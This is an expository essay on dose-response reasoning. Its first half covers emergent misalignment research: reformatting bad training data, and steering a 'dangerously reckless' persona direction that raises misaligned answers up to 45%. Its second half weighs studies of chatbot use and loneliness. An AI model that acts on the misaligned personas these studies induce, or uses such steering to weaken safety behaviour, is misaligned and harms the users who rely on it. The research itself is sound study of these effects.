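The same amount of bad data can have very different effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training examples without changing their meaning. For example, they turned a wrongly answered question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation into a request to complete a function that makes the same wrong decision. They also turned insecure code into bad programming advice. Misalignment was lower with the code format for every model and data set they tested, by 52.5% on average.

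Their explanation is that most test questions resemble requests for advice, so training on advice affects the answers more. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the closer prompts were not simply more dangerous to begin with.

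This helps to explain why GPT-4o needed 25% bad health advice but 75% insecure code before Wang's test detected misalignment. Health advice may be more corrupting, but it also looks more like the test questions, which makes misalignment easier to detect. The Python template in Dubiński's test has the same effect because it makes the question look more like the training data. The share of bad data that produces misalignment in one format is therefore a poor guide to the safe share in another. Similarly, the effect of a given share of junk posts depended on how researchers defined junk.

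Rewriting may have changed more than the format. A function that returns a decision can leave out the reassuring prose an assistant would use when giving bad advice, and the model might learn something about its character from that prose. A further test could keep the full explanation in both versions, as a comment in the code and as ordinary text in the advice.

### A persona direction at rising strength

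Researchers can avoid the tangle of steps, examples and loss by changing the activations directly, without any training. In *steering*, they add a direction **v** to the activations **h** while the model answers:

**h**′ = **h** + *α***v**

The strength *α* is the dose, and the experimenter assigns it.

Nadaf obtained the directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any bad fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description. Nadaf combined the differences from medicine, finance, sport and programming and added the result to the original model at five increasing strengths. The misalignment rates were 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained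 coherent. A random direction of the same length, added at the same strengths, caused no misalignment.

The random direction rules out the explanation that any disturbance of this size disrupts safety training, but it is a weaker control for other explanations. The activations in this model have 5,120 dimensions, and the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction the model uses is typically about 1/√5,120, or 0.014. Adding a random direction may therefore barely affect what the model does, while adding a meaningful one of the same length changes a great deal. Nadaf also drew only one random direction, so the flat line is little evidence of how much the effects of such directions vary.

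*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests directions for steering model behaviour in general against three controls. The first is a random direction of equal length. The second is made from the same examples as the real direction but with shuffled labels, to test whether the contrast between the labels matters. The third disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does, because a random push can be too weak for a fair comparison. The real directions shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed close to zero. For misalignment, a direction for a harmless persona, such as a cheerful or formal speaker, would also be a useful control, to show whether any change of persona weakens good behaviour.

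Several other experiments have found directions that cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues induced misalignment in GPT-4o by adding the toxic persona feature, and reduced it in misaligned models by subtracting the feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned open models after steering single features. But the directions may not be universal. When Li and colleagues extracted one from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

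Strong steering eventually makes a model incoherent, which bends the dose-response curve downwards. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B was most severe at a moderate strength. At a strength of 5, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Even if none of those four had been misaligned, the true rate among coherent answers could have been as high as 53%, so the low misalignment at that strength is not a sign of recovery.

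Like the rate of wrong answers to factual questions, the measured rate of misaligned answers can be the share of answers that are coherent multiplied by the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. At the next strength above Nadaf's usable range, the measured rate fell, although 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Counting only coherent answers does not solve the problem, because steering affects which answers stay coherent. Those answers may come from the questions that steering affects least, or from those that a villainous character can answer most fluently. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. When nearly all answers are coherent, as in Nadaf's first five doses, both ways of counting give almost the same curve.

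A model can still answer coherently at a steering dose that never occurs in practice. Nadaf's strongest usable dose made the original model more misaligned (45.4%) than the fine-tuned model used for comparison (27.7%). To relate steering doses to fine-tuning, a researcher could measure how far fine-tuning moves the activations along the persona direction, then steer the original model by exactly that amount.

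Nadaf also tested the link by removing the direction. Removing it from the fine-tuned model's activations as the model answered reduced misalignment by 36%, so other changes may account for the rest. Removing a random set of directions throughout fine-tuning left the misalignment rate at 27.5%, while removing this direction prevented misalignment completely. But the model then also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have kept it from learning from bad examples at all, in which case the result would be weak evidence about how narrow training causes broad misalignment.

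## Hours of chatbot use and loneliness

People choose how long to talk to a chatbot, much as a model determines the length of its own reasoning. A finding that heavy users are lonelier therefore doesn't by itself show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

The best-known evidence comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes.

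People who talked for longer had worse scores on all four outcomes at the end of the trial:

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 0.04 |

The coefficients adjust for each person's earlier score on the same outcome. If the unit of daily use is one minute, ten extra minutes a day are associated with 0.3 more points of loneliness, but if it is one standard deviation, the same ten minutes are associated with a smaller increase. The last two outcomes also overlap with the dose, since problematic use includes excessive use.

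### What the random assignment showed

The first version of the study reported that, at equal daily use, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely than people assigned to text (by 0.04 and 0.03) and less dependent on the chatbot. It also reported that people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own.

Comparing people "at equal daily use" is a problem because the assigned condition affected how long they talked, with averages of 4.35 minutes a day for text and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Suppose that the voice has no effect on loneliness but adds two minutes to everyone's daily use, and that lonely people talk for two minutes longer than others. With text, lonely people talk for six minutes and others for four. With the voice, lonely people talk for eight minutes and others for six. Among people who talk for six minutes, every text user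 is lonely and no voice user is. Adjusting for minutes would therefore make the voice appear to reduce loneliness even though it has no effect.

The reported differences were also small enough to be due to chance. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77 and predicted the final scores with a coefficient of 0.88, which leaves an unexplained spread of about 0.37 points in the final scores. With roughly 330 people for each kind of chatbot, two groups would often differ by 0.03 points even if the kind of chatbot had no effect.

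A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, though people who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes in every condition. The randomised comparisons therefore give no clear evidence of harm or benefit from a particular voice or topic. They also can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because everyone in the trial used one.

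### Why the minutes remain self-selected

Random assignment made the nine groups similar at the start, but people who talked for 20 minutes a day may still have differed in other ways from people who talked for three. The curve for daily use is therefore observational evidence, even though the data come from a randomised trial.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study, which removes some of the initial difference between heavy and light users. But questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. If two people start with the same score and one talks to the chatbot much more, that person may well be lonelier than the score suggests, and a later questionnaire is likely to show it.

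Suppose that nobody's true loneliness changes, and that it has a correlation *r* with daily use. Let *q* be the share of the variance in questionnaire scores that reflects true loneliness. After adjustment for the starting score, the standardised coefficient of use on final loneliness is

*r*√*q* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *r*²*q*)

If *r* is 0.3, the coefficient is 0.03 when *q* is 90% and 0.08 when *q* is 70%, so coefficients this small can appear even when chatbot use has no effect.

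The explanation that lonely people use chatbots more is called *reverse causation*, because the supposed outcome causes the dose. In a survey by the French research centre CRÉDOC, 6% of people with none of five complaints, such as insomnia, nervousness and depression, used AI for emotional purposes, compared with 17% of those with four or five. It is natural to draw this gradient the other way round, with distress on the horizontal axis and chatbot use as the response.

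A third factor could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use. If someone's relationship ends in the second week of a trial, they may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for their starting loneliness score can't account for this, because the breakup came later.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to deal with such differences by matching. They compared changes in the posts of 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about their own Replika, a companion chatbot, with changes in the posts of similar people who did not use one. After people joined the Replika forums, their language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to the comparison groups. This method removes differences that stay constant over time, but not the effect of an event that led someone to try Replika. Their language about grief also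 increased, so some users may have turned to the chatbot after a death, which would also explain some of the loneliness.

### Repeated surveys and the order of events

Surveying the same people several times can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to rise first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in four Western countries for a year. They surveyed participants every four months, and 979 of the 2,149 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). At each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

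The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

Results on both measures support reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use, but only those on the single question suggest that chatbot use also makes people lonelier. The single question may pick up short-term changes that the broader measure misses. It may also be noisier, in which case adjusting for earlier answers would leave more confounding. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

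The researchers also asked about major life events, including moving house, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, none of these preceded an increase in chatbot use. A breakup predicted weaker social connection four months later, but not more use. This makes these events less plausible as the third factor behind both use and loneliness, but doesn't rule out others. For example, slowly worsening depression could first keep someone at home with a chatbot and only later leave them feeling isolated, which is the same order we would see if chatbot use caused the loneliness. And if an event raised both use and loneliness within the same four-month interval, the data wouldn't show which rose first.

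### Companionship and small social networks

For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Stanford University, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners. Those who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.27. The MIT and OpenAI trial pointed in the opposite direction, but it measured dose differently. The survey's intensity measure combined frequency of use with attitudes, such as taking pride in using the chatbot, and cheerful people may answer both the attitude and well-being questions more positively.

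The 11.8% of users whose main purpose was companionship reported lower well-being than the others, and the gap was wider among intensive users. It widened because reported well-being rose with intensity among people with other purposes, with a slope of 0.30, but stayed about the same among companionship users, whose slope was 0.31 lower, or about −0.01. The wider gap therefore doesn't seem to show that companionship becomes more harmful at higher doses.

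People with fewer close friends and relatives confided more in chatbots and were more likely to use them mainly for companionship. They also reported lower well-being, so a small network could explain part of the association between companionship use and low well-being. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companionship use made up for a small network, or that its association with well-being differed meaningfully with network size. They acknowledge that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots.

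Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), links intense use among people with small social networks to poor well-being. In the study's regression, however, intensity had a coefficient of 0.25 for someone with an average network, and this fell by 0.11 for each standard deviation of additional network size. More intensive use therefore went with higher well-being both for people with networks one standard deviation below average (a slope of about 0.36) and for people one above (about 0.14), and the association was stronger for those with small networks. The interaction also means that a large network went with a smaller advantage in well-being among intensive users, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret it. Neither interpretation shows how cutting down would affect an isolated person.

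Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use helped explain loneliness. Neuroticism and social network size are plausible confounders, since both could also influence how much people use a chatbot.

The Stanford team later surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Living with AI Companions* that intensity of use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second (coefficient −0.03, well within the range of chance). They did find a small negative indirect association, in which early use predicted later use and later use was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with people in person, which could explain most of their lower well-being.

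However, the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so some participants might have been using chatbots more because they had already become unhappy and withdrawn. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned, and those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from unmeasured differences.

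### An experiment that assigned daily conversations

A trial can avoid these problems by randomly assigning the use itself. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) did this in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* with French adults. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants, split evenly between the two groups.

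The request substantially increased social and emotional use of AI. People who received it became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and reported more depressive feelings. They also ate more dinners alone and, Osmonbekov reports, spent less time in person with friends and family. But they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

Because assignment was random, earlier loneliness, breakups and depression are unlikely to explain these differences. The analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), compares everyone assigned to the conversations with everyone in the control group, whether or not they followed the instructions. This keeps the groups comparable, but it measures the effect of being asked to talk to AI, which is probably smaller than the effect of doing so every day.

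The effects in the French experiment run in the same direction as the curves from the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which heavier users were lonelier and socialised less. This makes it less likely that reverse causation fully explains those curves, but it doesn't confirm their slope. The experiment's published abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The planned sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has a standard deviation of 2, that is a change of 0.12 points, so the effects could be statistically clear and still very small for most people. The experiment also measured the effects of a request, while the coefficients in the earlier trial relate to length of use. Comparing the two would require knowing how much the request increased the time people spent talking to AI.

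The experiment also changed two things at once. People in the treatment group talked to AI and spent time every day thinking about their feelings and concerns. The analysis plan lists both rumination and AI replacing human company as possible causes of harm. A control group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would help separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on problems.

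The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller experiment at the university, in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal for two weeks. Only those who texted another student reported feeling less lonely afterwards. This suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a person, but not that it makes people lonelier.

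Other experiments have found benefits over shorter periods. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes one in which people felt less lonely after a single 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and another that found a similar benefit with daily conversations for a week. These results can be compatible with the French experiment, because a conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening and still make someone less likely to arrange dinner with a friend. Any loneliness this caused would take longer to show in their answers.

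The French researchers also relied on self-reports. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), participants counted their own days of conversation, and nobody recorded what they discussed. Participants knew which instructions they had received, so some may have reported the effects they expected a month with a chatbot to have. Reports of eating dinner alone are probably less open to this bias than reports of feelings. People who talk to a chatbot because they were asked to may also react differently from people who seek one out.

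### What several assigned amounts would add

Fréget and colleagues compared one assigned dose, a request to talk every day, with usual use. A comparison of two groups can show that the request did harm, but not the shape of the dose-response curve. Harm might rise steadily with each conversation, begin only above some amount, or come mostly from the first few minutes of each day.

Plotting loneliness against days of use within the treatment group would not solve this, because participants chose on how many of the 28 days they talked to AI. The dose would again be self-selected, like the number of placebo pills that men took in the Coronary Drug Project.

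Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested warmth as the dose instead of time. They steered Llama-3.1-70B to five strengths of relationship-seeking behaviour, from cold and formal to very warm and personal, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of them. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The model's appeal and people's attachment to it peaked at moderate warmth, which a trial with only the coldest and warmest versions could not have shown.

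Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. Kirk and colleagues also found that people who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with about the same emotional health as a separate group who had a single conversation, whereas the French experiment found harm. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a month or a single session, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the French result.

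A trial could test the effect of time by assigning people to have no personal conversations with AI, or to have them for 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day, with the same chatbot and topics. The app could end each session at the limit and record the actual minutes, but the analysis would use the assigned minutes. Another group could write about the same topics for 20 minutes a day. If loneliness rose with assigned time and the writers were no lonelier than the people assigned no conversations, the chatbot would be a more likely cause than rumination.

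Such a trial would need about 4,400 people per group to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between two groups, or 22,000 across all five, although a test for a steady trend across the doses would need fewer. Researchers would also struggle to justify asking lonely people to spend an hour a day on something that may make them lonelier. They could instead recruit people who already talk to chatbots for an hour or more a day and randomly ask some of them to cut down by a quarter, a half or entirely. This would test the claim in the people it is mostly about, who use chatbots far more than anyone did in the MIT and OpenAI trial.
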